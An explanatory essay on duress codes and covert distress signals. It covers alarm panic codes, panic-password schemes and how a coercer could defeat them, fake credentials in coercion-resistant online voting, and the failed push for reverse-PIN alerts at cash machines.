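# Duress Codes and Covert Distress Signals

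## What a duress signal is and what makes one work

A duress signal is a covert message that a person sends to tell a third party she is being forced to act, while she seems to comply with whoever is forcing her. Burglar alarms, bank counters, nuclear sites, airliners, merchant ships and some phones have some version of it. Britain's secret services gave one to the radio operators they sent into occupied Europe during the Second World War. A newer question is whether something similar could help AI researchers if a foreign state threatened their relatives to make them hand over secrets.

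Suppose an employee arrives early at an office with a burglar alarm, and a man with a gun orders her to switch it off. She can use her normal code or a duress code. Both silence the alarm and leave the panel showing its usual message, but the duress code also alerts an operator at a monitoring centre, who calls the police. *Panic Passwords*, a 2008 paper on such codes by Clark and Hengartner, uses a similar office for its first worked case. Its duress code is the normal one with the last two digits swapped, so 4682 would become 4628. Duress codes are an ordinary feature of alarm systems on the market. According to *What is the Duress code?*, a help page from the panel maker Resideo, the panel appears to behave normally while the system silently notifies the monitoring service.

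### The parts of the system

The employee is the sender and the man with the gun is the coercer. A coercer can also be a state, or a person who is nowhere near when the victim acts. The receiver is the person or system responsible for noticing the signal and acting on it, which here means the panel, then the operator, then the police. The coercer can see the visible response, in which the alarm goes quiet and the door opens, but not the hidden reaction, which is the alert to the monitoring centre. The second code is a duress code, or panic password, which is a PIN or password that appears to work normally but alerts the system that someone is forcing its user.

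Designers can choose the visible response and the hidden reaction separately. The office panel calls for help without changing anything the coercer can see. A bank could instead reduce the sum available for withdrawal and alert nobody, or it could reduce the sum and also call for help.

A duress signal depends on the sender and receiver having agreed on it in private beforehand, because someone who is already being watched by a coercer cannot easily set one up. *Ask for Alice* (Imanda and Rasmussen, 2023) presents a way to call for help through ordinary websites. Its design allows for a coercer who controls the network and can see the victim's screen, but it has to assume that he was absent when she enrolled.

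### Four forms

A victim enters a duress code into a machine when she has to type something anyway, so only the digits differ from her normal behaviour. A duress word is a word or phrase, agreed in advance, that she says to another person in ordinary conversation. In Ask for Angela, a scheme run by British bars and clubs, a customer who feels unsafe asks whether Angela is there, and staff who know the word should quietly get the customer to safety.

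A hidden button lets a victim call for help without typing or speaking. Louisville Metro Police's *Appropriate Use of Duress, Hold-Up and Panic Alarms* groups it with the floor pedal and the money clip, and distinguishes all three from the typed code. The code signals that someone is forcing the user to switch off the alarm, while the button signals a robbery in progress. The coercer can watch the victim type the code as long as he doesn't understand what it means, but he must not see her press the button.

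Wartime radio operators could signal duress by leaving out a mark that they had agreed to include in every normal message, such as a particular misspelling. A captor who did not know about the mark had nothing to spot, because the operator added nothing to the message. However, the receiver had to notice that the mark was missing, and could not easily tell whether the operator had been captured or was tired and had forgotten it.

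### Five steps that all have to work

Whatever its form, a signal helps only if five things go right in a row:

1. The victim remembers it.
2. She dares to use it.
3. The coercer does not notice.
4. The receiver notices and believes it.
5. Help arrives in time, and does not make matters worse.

If each of the five steps succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.9 per step, it is 0.59. These figures are invented, and real steps are not independent. Drills make staff more likely both to remember a code and to dare to use it, so those two steps tend to succeed together, which raises the true figure above the product. Steps three and four can conflict, because a hint faint enough for the coercer to miss may also be missed by the receiver. Suppose half of all hints are obvious, so that the receiver always catches them and the coercer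 misses 60 percent. The other half are faint, so that the coercer always misses them and the receiver catches 60 percent. Each step then succeeds 80 percent of the time, but both succeed together only 60 percent of the time, compared with the 64 percent that multiplication gives.

Nobody has measured the whole chain for any real system. The scattered evidence on single steps does not make 0.8 look pessimistic.

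**Remembering.** In *Do You Know Your Duress Code?*, Bocker, a security consultant writing for the US firearms industry's trade association, thinks the code is the right response to a gunman at opening time, but finds that shops often leave it inactive, forget it or never practise it. The closest thing to an experiment comes from online voting. In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) gave 120 people in a Boston-area park a real voting credential and at least the chance to make fake ones, which look identical but cast votes that the system silently discards. A voter can hand a fake to a coercer, much as the employee types her second code. Although 96 percent of participants understood the idea, 10 percent mistakenly voted with a fake when told to use the real one. They had made the credentials shortly before and were under no threat, so the study does not show how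 many would still know which was which a year later or at gunpoint.

**Daring.** Much official advice puts the victim's safety before the signal. Under South Australia Police's *CODE A*, a set of rules for robberies, staff obey the robber and leave the alarm until it is safe. A compliance adviser on BankersOnline says some US banks have staff wait until the robber has gone, and attributes the hesitation to fear of how the police will respond. That caution is reasonable. A clerk who remembers the code and is deciding whether to use it still has three steps ahead of her. If each has an invented 0.8 chance of success, she has a 51 percent chance of getting useful help and a 20 percent chance of being caught by the coercer, which is not worth the risk if he only wants the money in the till.

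**Escaping notice.** Imanda and Rasmussen reject code words because a phrase that does not fit the conversation can give the sender away. Their design hides the call for help inside a random number that a browser already sends when it opens a secure connection. They prove that a coercer who watches both the screen and the traffic cannot tell a call for help from normal browsing, as long as he does not also analyse timing and traffic patterns. Public schemes give up some of this protection to reach more people, because a coercer can also read a venue's poster with the word "Angela" on it.

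**Noticing and believing.** In November 2024 the BBC sent two researchers, posing as a couple on a date, to 25 London venues that advertised Ask for Angela. At 13 of them, staff did not respond properly to the code word. One man who said he was the manager told the researcher that nobody called Angela worked there. The scheme's director cited high staff turnover, which makes consistent training difficult. But staff at a Brixton venue led the researcher to a safe space within seconds, so the code word can work where people know it.

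A duress signal must also be believed, which is difficult mainly because false alerts can far outnumber genuine ones. An employee who disarms an alarm on 250 mornings a year and types the duress code by mistake once in a thousand tries will send a false alert every four years. If a robber forces the door of an office like hers once a century, the police get 25 false alerts for each genuine one. (These rates are invented too.) She does not learn of her mistake, because the panel shows no sign of the alert that a gunman could notice. A duress code that resembles the everyday code is easy to remember but also easy to enter by accident. The False Alarm Reduction Association's *Model Alarm Ordinance* (2024), a template for American local law, forbids alarm companies to program "one plus" codes, in which the user adds one to the last digit, so that 1234 becomes 1235. It also requires technicians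 to remove any they find. Louisville's police go further and do not recommend duress codes for the general public. They would reserve them for people at special risk, such as those who look after large sums of money, with special training and frequent drills.

Emergency buttons also produce false alarms. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), written at the request of Congress, describes a trial of emergency buttons on cash machines in Oakland, California, in the early 1990s. The buttons produced 500 alerts in less than six months, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons.

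To be useful, a duress signal must bring help that arrives in time and doesn't put the victim in more danger. In 2006, US police reached 26 percent of reported robberies within five minutes and another 39 percent in six to ten, according to figures the Federal Trade Commission cites. A robber at a cash machine rarely needs five minutes. A fast response can also be dangerous. Louisville's police sometimes answer these alarms with lights and sirens, so a coercer who is still inside learns that the victim has raised the alarm. The BankersOnline adviser hopes officers will stay outside until a designated employee comes out to them, and suggests that banks agree on this with local police beforehand. Imanda and Rasmussen expressly exclude what happens after the signal arrives from their paper, so their proof covers only the third of the five steps.

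### Who is coercing, from where and for how long

Clark and Hengartner distinguish non-persistent coercers, such as a robber who is in the room and in a hurry, from persistent ones, such as an employer who can pressure an employee over her vote for as long as he likes. A persistent coercer has time to learn how a system works, watch for consequences and punish the victim for them later. Imanda and Rasmussen had abusive partners in mind. Calls to domestic violence hotlines fell in some parts of the United States during the Covid-19 pandemic, and experts suspected that victims shut in with their abusers could not safely phone. Help that takes an hour to arrive is too late for a robbery victim but may be soon enough for a victim of abuse. However, a police visit that ends without an arrest leaves the abuse victim at home with a man who now knows that she called.

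Distance matters as much as time, because a coercer can send the victim to work alone while holding or threatening someone elsewhere, such as a spouse or a parent. The victim of a coercer with an absent hostage could tell her colleagues, but she fears the coercer will see the results, such as police cars outside or a failed transfer. A silent alarm at the office brings officers to the wrong place. The reaction to a signal has to stay hidden for as long as the hostage is in danger, which may be far longer than a robbery lasts. When a state threatens an employee's family in its own territory, the coercer is persistent, the hostage is absent, and the police where the employee works cannot reach the family.

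### Why nobody has good counts

Clark and Hengartner found very little published work on duress codes and asked for user studies. Secrecy is one reason for the gap, since they note that military and intelligence work on the subject would be classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of it exists. Eighteen years later, *ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for making stolen password files harder to crack, mentions a duress password that logs the user in normally and raises a silent alarm, but only as an extension that nobody has evaluated.

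The larger gap is in the records. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that no public or commercial body appeared to collect data systematically on forced withdrawals at cash machines. Los Angeles police forms had a box for cash-machine robberies, but it did not show whether the robber forced the withdrawal or struck afterwards. A duress code could have helped only in the first case. Some years later, Police Magazine reported that the FBI still did not require police forces to keep statistics on cash-machine crime. Britain's code-word scheme is no better documented. In response to a 2023 request, the Metropolitan Police said it held no figures on how many London venues took part or how many people knew of the scheme. The SIA (2024), which regulates the private security industry, had received one intelligence report mentioning the scheme in over eight years. Neither body runs the scheme,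 but both are obvious places to look for records of it.

Crime statistics also don't show when a duress signal worked. The Portland Press Herald reported that a clerk at a doughnut shop in Auburn, Maine, pressed a panic button when a man with a handgun asked for money. She told him she had to fetch someone with the keys, then locked herself and a colleague in the back room while police surrounded the shop. A crime table would list this only as a robbery. A genuine signal can even be counted as a false alarm. The model ordinance classifies an alarm as false if the responding officer finds no evidence of a crime, which could happen if a frightened victim tells the officer at the door that all is well.

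Three questions apply to every duress system, from bank alarms to hijack codes: how often people have used it under real coercion, how often it has gone off with no coercer present, and how often a receiver has missed a victim's signal. The last is usually the hardest to answer, because an unnoticed signal is recorded only if the sender survives to describe it or someone later reviews the messages.

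## Panic passwords and how a coercer can defeat them

A gunman who has never heard of duress codes will suspect nothing when an employee types four digits. In a paper presented at a security workshop in July 2008, Clark and Hengartner considered a coercer who knows exactly how the alarm works. They concluded that the usual arrangement, one normal password and one panic password, is secure only under narrow conditions. Other situations need other schemes, each with its own weakness.

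### Alice, Bob and Oscar

The model has three participants: Alice, the victim; Bob, the honest receiver, usually a server or an alarm panel; and Oscar, the coercer. When Alice enters a password, Bob carries out a hidden reaction and gives a visible response. If the password is invalid, Bob shows an error message, which Oscar can also see.

Clark and Hengartner make four assumptions about Oscar:

1. He knows how the scheme works, and only the passwords themselves are secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle.
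2. He sees what Alice types, and he can force her to tell him a password so that he can type it himself.
3. He can make her log in again and again with a different password each time, which is the iteration attack.
4. He can make her write down every password she knows and then pick one at random. This forced-randomization attack defeats any plan she has about which password to give up first.

Many real robbers are less capable than this. But a scheme that works only against ignorant robbers stops working once its manual is online.

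Four parameters distinguish one situation from another. Persistence is how long Oscar can keep up the pressure. When Bob is given a panic password, his hidden reaction, his visible response or both can differ from normal.

Oscar's goal can be strict or lenient. A burglar who will be caught if the silent alarm goes off even once needs Alice to enter her real password at every login. A man who wants to cast one valid vote in her name can succeed even if the system discards nine others. The two goals differ only if Oscar can make Alice log in more than once.

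The remaining parameter is whether the designer has to prevent screening, signaling or both. Screening means that Oscar can tell a panic password from the real one, or can convince Alice that he can. Signaling, in this paper, means that Alice can prove to Oscar that she is using her real password, not that she is calling for help. She might want to prove this if she were selling him her vote. If she can't, a buyer has little reason to pay, because she could be cheating him with a panic password.

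### Two passwords

Clark and Hengartner call the ordinary arrangement 2P. It suits the office alarm, where Oscar needs every login to use the normal code because he cannot get away before help comes. Once Alice has typed the panic code, 4628, the monitoring centre has received the alert, and making her type the normal code, 4682, does not cancel it.

Randomization works better for Oscar. Suppose Alice has one real password and *k* panic passwords, and Oscar knows *k* because he knows the scheme. He makes her write all *k* + 1 on slips of paper, shuffles them and draws one. Only one is real, so he draws it with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Under 2P, *k* is 1 and his chance is one half. Alice could write a made-up number in place of the real code, but if he draws it, the panel shows an error and he knows she lied. Clark and Hengartner think that even odds of arrest would deter most burglars. Nine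 panic codes would cut his chance to one in ten, but Alice would have to remember ten codes.

Extra codes do much less against a coercer who needs only one good transaction. If he tries the *k* + 1 passwords one at a time in random order, the chance that he has used the real one after *m* tries is *m*/(*k* + 1), so he is certain to have used it once he has tried them all. The paper's example is a cash machine that issues marked banknotes when Alice enters her panic PIN. Oscar can recognise marked notes, but not on the spot, and he expects to be gone before the police arrive. He therefore makes Alice withdraw money twice, with two different PINs. 2P always fails against this goal, because one of the two bundles is unmarked and Oscar can identify it later.

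A panic code's security also depends on the rule that links it to the real code. If Oscar knows that the panic code swaps the last two digits, he can work out 4682 from 4628. He still cannot tell which of them is real, because each is the swap of the other, and the same is true of a reversed PIN. The "one plus" codes that the alarm industry now forbids lack this protection. Given 1234 and 1235, Oscar knows that 1234 is the real code, because the panic code is always one higher. Some rules produce a panic code that Oscar can recognize from a single entry. *Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2019 research poster by Harsha and Atallah, gives the example of moving the first letter of a password to the end, which turns "Securepassword123" into "ecurepassword123S".

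### Locking the account

A robber at a cash machine has to leave soon, and Clark and Hengartner's second scheme, 2P-lock, relies on this. Alice again has a real PIN and a panic PIN. If she enters both within a set period, the bank locks her account for longer than Oscar can stay. Suppose the period is an hour and the lock lasts a day. Alice enters her panic PIN and receives marked notes. If Oscar then demands a different PIN and she enters the real one, the machine pays out nothing and the account is locked for a day.

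Entering both the real PIN and the panic PIN has to lock the account, whichever comes first. If the panic PIN alone triggered the lock, Oscar could force Alice to use the real one by threatening to hurt her if the account locked. Because any two different PINs trigger it, Oscar cannot tell from the lock which one she entered first.

Oscar still has a one-in-two chance if he picks between the PINs at random. He does better if he saw Alice withdraw money twenty minutes earlier, since he knows she has already used her real PIN within the hour. Any PIN that now locks the account must be the panic PIN, so his threat works again. A persistent coercer can also wait for the lock to expire. In an election, the lock would even help an employer who wanted to stop Alice voting, because he could make her lock herself out on polling day.

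### Panic passwords without end

A persistent coercer can exhaust any list of panic passwords that Alice has memorised. In the P-Compliment scheme, she has one real password and anything else she types is a panic password, so she can always supply another if the coercer demands it.

This also causes problems for Alice when no one is coercing her. If her password is "harbour" and she types "harbuor", the system silently discards her vote. It can't warn her, because Oscar would see the same warning when she was deceiving him. She could vote several times to be safe, but repeated attempts wouldn't protect an employee disarming a burglar alarm, since a single typo would alert the police.

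5-Dictionary restores the error message. A valid password is any five words from a standard dictionary. One combination, such as "anchor velvet pigeon ladder winter", is Alice's real password, and every other combination signals duress. Under pressure she can type "candle river monkey basket thunder" or any other five dictionary words that come to mind. Most typing slips, such as "pigoen", are not in the dictionary, so she gets an error and tries again. Iteration fails because she can always invent another combination. Randomization fails too, because she can fill Oscar's list with invented combinations, all of which the system accepts, and leave out the real one. The 1/(*k* + 1) result depended on Oscar knowing how many passwords to demand.

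Clark and Hengartner give the strength of such a password as up to 73 bits, or 2⁷³ possibilities. That figure is right if the order of the words counts, since a dictionary of 25,000 words allows 25,000⁵ ordered sequences of five, which is about 9.8 × 10²¹, or 73 bits. But the paper defines the password as a set of five words, so order does not count. Five different words can be arranged in 120 ways, which leaves about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ possible passwords, or 66 bits.

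Either figure would be ample against guessing if people chose their words at random. Word order matters more for the user. Kulyk and Neumann, in *Human Factors in Coercion Resistant Internet Voting* (2020), object that the scheme does not protect a voter who is unsure of the order of her words. If order counts, she may enter a panic password without knowing it. Ignoring order would make her mistake harmless, and losing seven bits seems acceptable for that. They also suggest removing words that differ by a single letter, since a one-letter mistake can turn "winter" into "winner".

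5-Click uses pictures instead of words. Alice sees five images, one at a time, and clicks once on each. The valid targets might be faces, such as those on the cover of the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper*. Her real password is one particular face in each picture, and clicking any other face in even one picture signals duress. Clicking the background gives an error. The pictures must appear in the same sequence whatever she clicks, or Oscar could use an unfamiliar picture as evidence that she had lied. Alice can still signal duress without noticing if she accidentally clicks a neighbouring face. The number of faces also limits the scheme's strength. If each picture had 30, for example, there would be 30⁵ combinations, about 24 million, which is less than 25 bits.

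Clark and Hengartner had heard that some US government agencies use another variant, in which the correct password with a wrong PIN signals duress. Any mistake in typing the PIN then causes a false alarm, and the coercer learns the correct password. To reduce these false alarms, Harsha and Atallah's poster replaces the PIN with a keyword from a themed dictionary, such as bird names, whose spellings differ enough that a typo rarely turns one into another. The user has one correct bird name, any other name in the dictionary signals duress, and a misspelt name gives an error.

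Oscar still learns her password, so only the bird protects the account. If the dictionary held 300 birds, a coercer who needed one good login and did not care about alarms could try them all. Harsha and Atallah assume a cautious coercer who never does anything certain to set off the alarm, so their scheme suits cases like the office burglar's rather than the vote thief's.

Oscar, the coercer, can also test Alice by asking for her password more than once. Someone giving her real password would give the same answer each time, so if Alice invents a false one in March, she has to remember it when he asks again in June. Even if a scheme lets her make up panic passwords on the spot, she still has to remember them if Oscar might ask again.

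### When Bob is not honest

All these schemes assume that Oscar has no allies among the people who run the system. The keyword idea comes from Stefanov and Atallah's *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators* (2010), which considers a coercer with several victims, some of whom cooperate with him. It requires that he be unable to tell which ones cooperate.

Harsha and Atallah consider a stronger coercer, who can compromise several administrators and watch all the network traffic. A corrupt administrator could see an ordinary silent alarm, so their system sends no alert. Instead, every login overwrites an encrypted value in the password file. The user's own keyword leaves the underlying value unchanged, any other keyword changes it, and fresh random encryption makes the two cases look alike. Only an outside authority with the decryption key, such as the police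 or an alarm company, can compare the value with the correct one. Help may be delayed, since it cannot set out until the authority has checked.

### Decoy data and password resets

In the cases so far, a panic password has mostly changed things that Oscar cannot see. The design is harder when the system must show him false information, such as invented credit card numbers on a server he wants to rob. With 2P, he can demand both passwords and compare the results, knowing that one set of data is real. Allowing unlimited panic passwords helps only if the server can also generate an unlimited supply of convincing false data.

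Suppose instead that the server has 100 prepared decoys and picks one at random for each panic password. Only one password opens the real data, so anything that appears under two different passwords must be a decoy. By the birthday paradox, a repeat is more likely than not by the thirteenth panic password. Oscar can rule out decoys this way and keep threatening Alice until she gives him the real password. Keeping the number of decoys secret does not prevent repeats. Clark and Hengartner found no general solution, because what looks genuine depends on the data. Hidden volumes on encrypted disks and decoy cryptocurrency wallets have the same problem.

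Oscar can also reset Alice's password. Many systems let a user who has forgotten her password set a new one by supplying other information, such as answers to security questions. Oscar forces Alice to give him that information, then sets a new password that he knows is real. This defeats every scheme described so far, however many panic passwords it allows. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner saw no alternative to making people create and reset passwords in person, in a place where a coercer cannot follow, such as a bank branch. This protects the few people under coercion but inconveniences everyone who has forgotten a password.

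### Fake credentials in online voting

Cryptographers have worked out the idea in most detail for online elections, where the voter has no booth to hide in. The founding design comes from Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). It works in four steps:

1. When Alice registers, she receives a secret credential, in effect a long random number, through a channel that Oscar cannot tap. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy next to her name.
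2. To vote, she posts an encrypted ballot and an encrypted copy of her credential anonymously on a public board.
3. If Oscar demands her credential, she gives him a fake one that looks just like it. He can vote with it, or watch her do so. She votes again with the real one when he has gone.
4. The counting authorities shuffle the ballots and compare each encrypted credential with the published list without decrypting either. They discard ballots that match no entry, and nobody learns who cast them.

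One definition of coercion resistance uses a game between a voter, Alice, and a coercer, Oscar. Alice tosses a coin that Oscar can't see. If it lands heads, she gives him a fake credential and casts her own vote, and if it lands tails, she gives him the real one and does not vote. Oscar casts whatever ballots he likes, reads everything on the public board and guesses how the coin fell. The system is coercion-resistant if his guesses are at most negligibly better than they would be if he saw only the election result.

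The definition has to allow for what the election result reveals, because the result alone can show that Alice disobeyed. Suppose Oscar forbids Alice to vote and knows that the hundred other voters will all take part. If the total is 101, he knows that she voted. No cryptography can prevent this, so her safety depends partly on Oscar being uncertain about what the other voters will do.

Juels and colleagues assumed that Oscar works from a distance and does not watch Alice constantly. The credential in their scheme is also too long for her to memorise or invent, so she needs a device to store the real one and produce the fake. In *Selections* (2012), Clark and Hengartner replaced the credential with a 5-Dictionary password, which Alice can fake in her head while Oscar stands beside her.

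*Selections* also tackles a problem that the 2008 paper left open: how Alice can check that a possibly dishonest Bob has registered her real password without gaining proof that she could show to Oscar. She brings, say, ten encrypted passwords to a private booth, where a machine re-encrypts each one and prints the results. She chooses which one to register only after they are printed, then scratches off the data that would reveal what it contains. At home she can check the other nine. A machine that tampers with one entry escapes detection only if she chooses that entry, a chance of one in ten.

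A simpler defence is to let people vote again later and count only the last vote, as Estonia does. It needs no fake credential, but it fails if Oscar stays with Alice until the polls close or keeps her voting card. A 2024 protocol called Loki was meant to remove this weakness without giving voters a credential to hide. The voter's secret was instead a list of the earlier ballots she had cast freely. Under coercion she would give a false list, and the server would therefore ignore the ballot.

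Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, showed that a coercer can guess the list by brute force, especially early in an election, when there is little history to guess. They then proved a general result, covering all the well-known designs, that no such system can protect a voter from coercion that may last until the polls close unless she and the authorities share a secret agreed in advance. This proves, at least for elections, what had been a rule of thumb. Their repaired version of Loki gives voters secret credentials again.

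### Can people use them?

Kulyk and Neumann reviewed 51 papers that proposed ways for online voters to deceive a coercer, 29 of which relied on fake credentials. They found that researchers had hardly tested whether voters could carry out the deceptions.

The Boston study by Merino and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out. They recruited 150 passers-by, aged 19 to 83, and paid each $20 for about half an hour. They randomly assigned them to five groups of 30, one of which was not told about fake credentials. Participants watched a video, imagined they were in a government office and used a kiosk to print credentials on paper. They put each one in an envelope and marked it with a pen so they could recognise the real one later. Then they activated the real credential on a phone and cast a mock vote.

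Of the 150 participants, 83 percent created their credentials without help and voted with the right one. Of the 92 who chose to make a fake credential, nine (10 percent) voted with a fake by mistake. One of the nine had thrown the real credential away. The other eight had marked their envelopes clearly and still used the wrong one, and the researchers could not establish why. Some may have misread the instructions, and some may have treated the researcher as the coercer and disobeyed on purpose. A few participants did hide their credentials under the table.

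The study also tested whether people would notice a rigged kiosk. In two of the groups, the kiosk replaced the real credential with a fake one, which could only cast votes that would not be counted. Participants could detect this only because the kiosk performed the steps in the wrong order. Of the 30 people who received no specific warning, 3 reported the problem to the researcher, compared with 14 of the 30 whose video had explained the danger.

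An earlier experiment tested something closer to panic passwords. Merino and colleagues report that Neto and colleagues (2018) had 80 students and other university members cast real and fake votes. Everyone who received the real credential on a memory stick or by email succeeded, compared with 85 percent of those who had to set their own password. All the participants were between 18 and 39, so the general public might do worse.

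*The Password You Hope You Never Use*, a survey of 281 people published by the Association for Computing Machinery in October 2025, found that respondents saw a use for panic passwords in critical institutions, where a successful attack could do great harm, and in personal accounts such as banking. These opinions are weak evidence of whether people could manage the password when they needed it. The difference between the two settings also matters for design, because a critical institution can train its staff and make them reset passwords in person, while few of a bank's many customers will ever practise.

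### The objection from stress

Callas (2025) called duress codes a bad idea in *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list that November. Callas argued that people under duress are especially likely to make errors and have never practised the code. If a victim at a cash machine mistypes it, the result is "just another PIN error", and a robber who recognises the code might shoot her. Gutmann (2025), in a reply under the same title, added that many emergency systems have this fault because they require someone to perform a complex task correctly the first time, under stress. Most people can find the exit when a fire alarm rings, but their ability to cope breaks down somewhere between that and overriding a failsafe.

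Mistyping under stress is a serious problem for 2P, where only one string signals duress. It is less serious for 5-Dictionary, where nearly any five words will signal duress and a victim who makes an error can try again. In P-Compliment, a mistyped password itself signals duress. The greater danger in 5-Dictionary and P-Compliment is that a frightened person may type the real password out of habit, which the system will treat as a normal login.

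Neither voting study shows how often this would happen. Merino and colleagues told participants to use the real credential and counted those who used a fake. A coerced voter has to use a fake, and the harmful mistake is to hand over the real one. Confusing the real credential with a fake can cause either mistake. About one in ten people who had made a fake picked the wrong envelope within half an hour, with no one threatening them, and a threat seems unlikely to improve their judgement. Choosing an envelope was also easier than typing a code, since participants only had to recognise their own marks.

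People can forget a code they haven't practised, even when they are not afraid. Merino and colleagues cite an older experiment in which 20 people tried to log in a week after choosing their secrets. Seven failed with a PIN and six with a password, but only one with a set of images. Someone who chooses a panic code at a bank and never uses it again has to remember it for much longer than a week. This is the biggest problem for 2P, which requires a second memorised code. In 5-Dictionary, Alice has to remember only the rule for making up a panic code. The result for images gives some support to 5-Click.

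Practice is an obvious remedy, but its consequences depend on how the system secretly responds to the code. An employee who practises on a live alarm sends the police to her office unless someone has warned the monitoring centre. A voter can cast fake votes as often as she likes, because the system discards them. The Boston researchers called their fake credentials "test credentials" and told participants they could use them to try out the system. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a bank customer with a second PIN, who cannot easily practise and may need the code only once in her life.

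A fair test would give people a panic code, wait several months and then ask for it without warning and under time pressure. Merino and colleagues knew of no voting system in use that would allow the long-term part of such a test.

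## The emergency PIN for cash machines

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2010 that no cash machine had ever had an emergency PIN of any kind. A rumour has circulated for about twenty years that a customer who is being robbed at a cash machine can call the police by typing her PIN backwards. By 2010, inventors had patented several versions of an emergency PIN, and legislators in three states had tried to make banks install one. The banks were not interested, partly because it might endanger customers, a risk that nobody had measured.

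### Typing the PIN backwards

Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman and former police officer, proposed a duress code for cash machines in July 1986. The following year he introduced the ATM Crime Prevention Act. *How Safe Is Your ATM (Automated Teller Machine)?* (Hudak, 1988) describes the bill's minimum standards, which included cameras, secure enclosures and an alarm that could be a button, a telephone or a code. The standards would have been voluntary for banks for three years and then compulsory. The bill would also have required the FBI to include cash-machine crime in its annual statistics, but it never got out of committee. Those statistics would have helped the Federal Trade Commission, which in 2010 could not work out how many crimes an emergency PIN might affect.

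An early patent, *Automatic teller system and method of operating same*, gave each customer a separate emergency PIN. The bank had to store a second number and the customer had to remember it. Joseph Zingher, a lawyer and inventor from Illinois, replaced the second number with a rule. His patent of March 1998, *Computerized system for discreet identification of duress transaction and/or duress access*, describes a check in three steps:

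1. The computer compares the number typed with the customer's PIN. If they match, the withdrawal goes ahead as usual.
2. If they don't match, the computer reverses the digits and compares again. A customer whose PIN is 1234 and who types 4321 now gets a match, so the computer alerts the police and the machine still pays out.
3. If neither version matches, the computer treats the entry as an ordinary mistake.

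Zingher also listed possible responses to the alarm. The machine could stall by showing its screens slowly or displaying a false error message. It could dispense no more than $50 and give a withdrawal limit as the reason. The bank could flag the card across the network, so that inserting it in another machine would alert the police. However, a robber who knows the system could learn to recognise stalling and low limits, because both are visible.

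Of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, 100 are palindromes, which stay the same when reversed. Their owners could never raise the alarm by reversing them, because the entry would always match the normal PIN. Zingher's product, SafetyPIN, had two further rules for these PINs. If all four digits are the same, the customer adds one to each, so 2222 becomes 3333. Otherwise, she swaps the inner and outer digits, so 4334 becomes 3443. Adding one has the same weakness as the alarm industry's "one plus" codes, but it affects only ten PINs.

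A larger group of PINs is prone to false alarms. If the first and last digits are the same and the middle two differ, as in 1241, accidentally swapping the middle digits produces the reverse PIN. There are 900 such PINs, or 9 percent of the total.

### Choosing a colour

Russikoff, a rival inventor, thought that a frightened customer might forget any variation on her PIN. *Computerized password verification system and method for ATM transactions* (Russikoff, 2005) proposed showing her the possible answers instead. After she enters her ordinary PIN, the screen lists, say, ten colours. One is hers, and she selects it at every normal withdrawal. If she selects any other, the bank's computer sends a silent alarm and limits the cash. A company marketed a version of this system to banks as ATMOnGuard.

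The design resembles 5-Dictionary, in which one valid answer is real and all the others signal duress, but the victim doesn't have to invent anything. However, it adds a step to every withdrawal, and choosing the wrong colour by mistake calls the police. If customers did this once in a thousand withdrawals (an invented rate), a million withdrawals would produce 1,000 false alarms. The highest estimate of cash-machine crime that the Federal Trade Commission's staff found was about one per million transactions, so genuine alarms would be very hard to find among the mistakes.

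Neither inventor found a buyer. Zingher approached banks in Illinois, Georgia and Florida without success, and Kansas banks turned down a free trial. In early 2010 ATMOnGuard's seller was still trying to arrange a first test.

### Bills in four states

Illinois passed a law on reverse PINs, but the law never required anyone to use them. Senator Terry Link's original bill, filed on 18 February 2003, said that cash machines "must" send an alarm when a customer entered a PIN in reverse. Link then proposed changing "must" to "may", and a Senate committee agreed ten days after he filed the bill, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 562* (2003). Both houses passed the optional version, which took effect on 1 January 2004.

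A second act followed that August. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4652* (2004) shows that it began as a proposal to protect banks from liability whether or not they installed the system. The House replaced this with a statement that the law did not require any operator to accept reverse PINs. A state rule added in October, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Reverse Order Personal Identification Number Programming* (2004), required any operator that chose to accept them to tell its customers and the local police every year. Some robbers would have received this notice as bank customers themselves.

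No bank had taken up the option by July 2005, according to ATM Marketplace's *ATM crime alert system not catching on* (2005). Senator Jacqueline Collins tried to change "may" back to "must" in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1355* (2009), but the bill was still in committee when the Federal Trade Commission reported a year later. The optional clause remains in *205 ILCS 616/50*.

Other states did not get that far. In Kansas, a 2004 bill to require reverse PINs died in committee. Its sponsor, Senator Phil Journey, told ATM Marketplace that he would try again and that persuading colleagues could take years. A 2006 Georgia bill also failed. In New York, a similar bill failed in committee, and Assemblyman Joseph Lentol reintroduced it in January 2015, according to ATM Marketplace's *Not dead yet* (2015).

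Meanwhile, people were spreading the rumour that the system already existed. The fact-checking site Snopes dates the online claims to September 2006. Anyone who believed them and typed 4321 instead of 1234 would have entered a wrong PIN, and the robber would have seen the machine reject it.

### What Congress asked for

In the Credit CARD Act of 2009, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission nine months to study technology that would let a cash-machine customer under duress alert the police. Congress asked for the number and severity of the crimes such technology could prevent, the cost of installing it, and a comparison of at least three types. The Commission's staff economists found only two types, the emergency PIN and the alarm button.

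They consulted the Department of Justice, the Secret Service and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as well as police forces and towns that required alarm buttons. They also approached Diebold, which makes cash machines, the payments-software company ACI Worldwide, two trade associations and three patent holders. They sent questionnaires to five large banks and received replies from Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citibank.

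None of these sources had the data Congress wanted. No cash machine had ever had an emergency PIN, so crime before and after its introduction could not be compared. Nobody could count the robberies it might have interrupted, either. The FBI's bank crime statistics include some robberies at cash machines, but in most of those the robber had made a bank employee empty the machine. Robbing a customer at a cash machine is not a federal offence, so the statistics exclude it.

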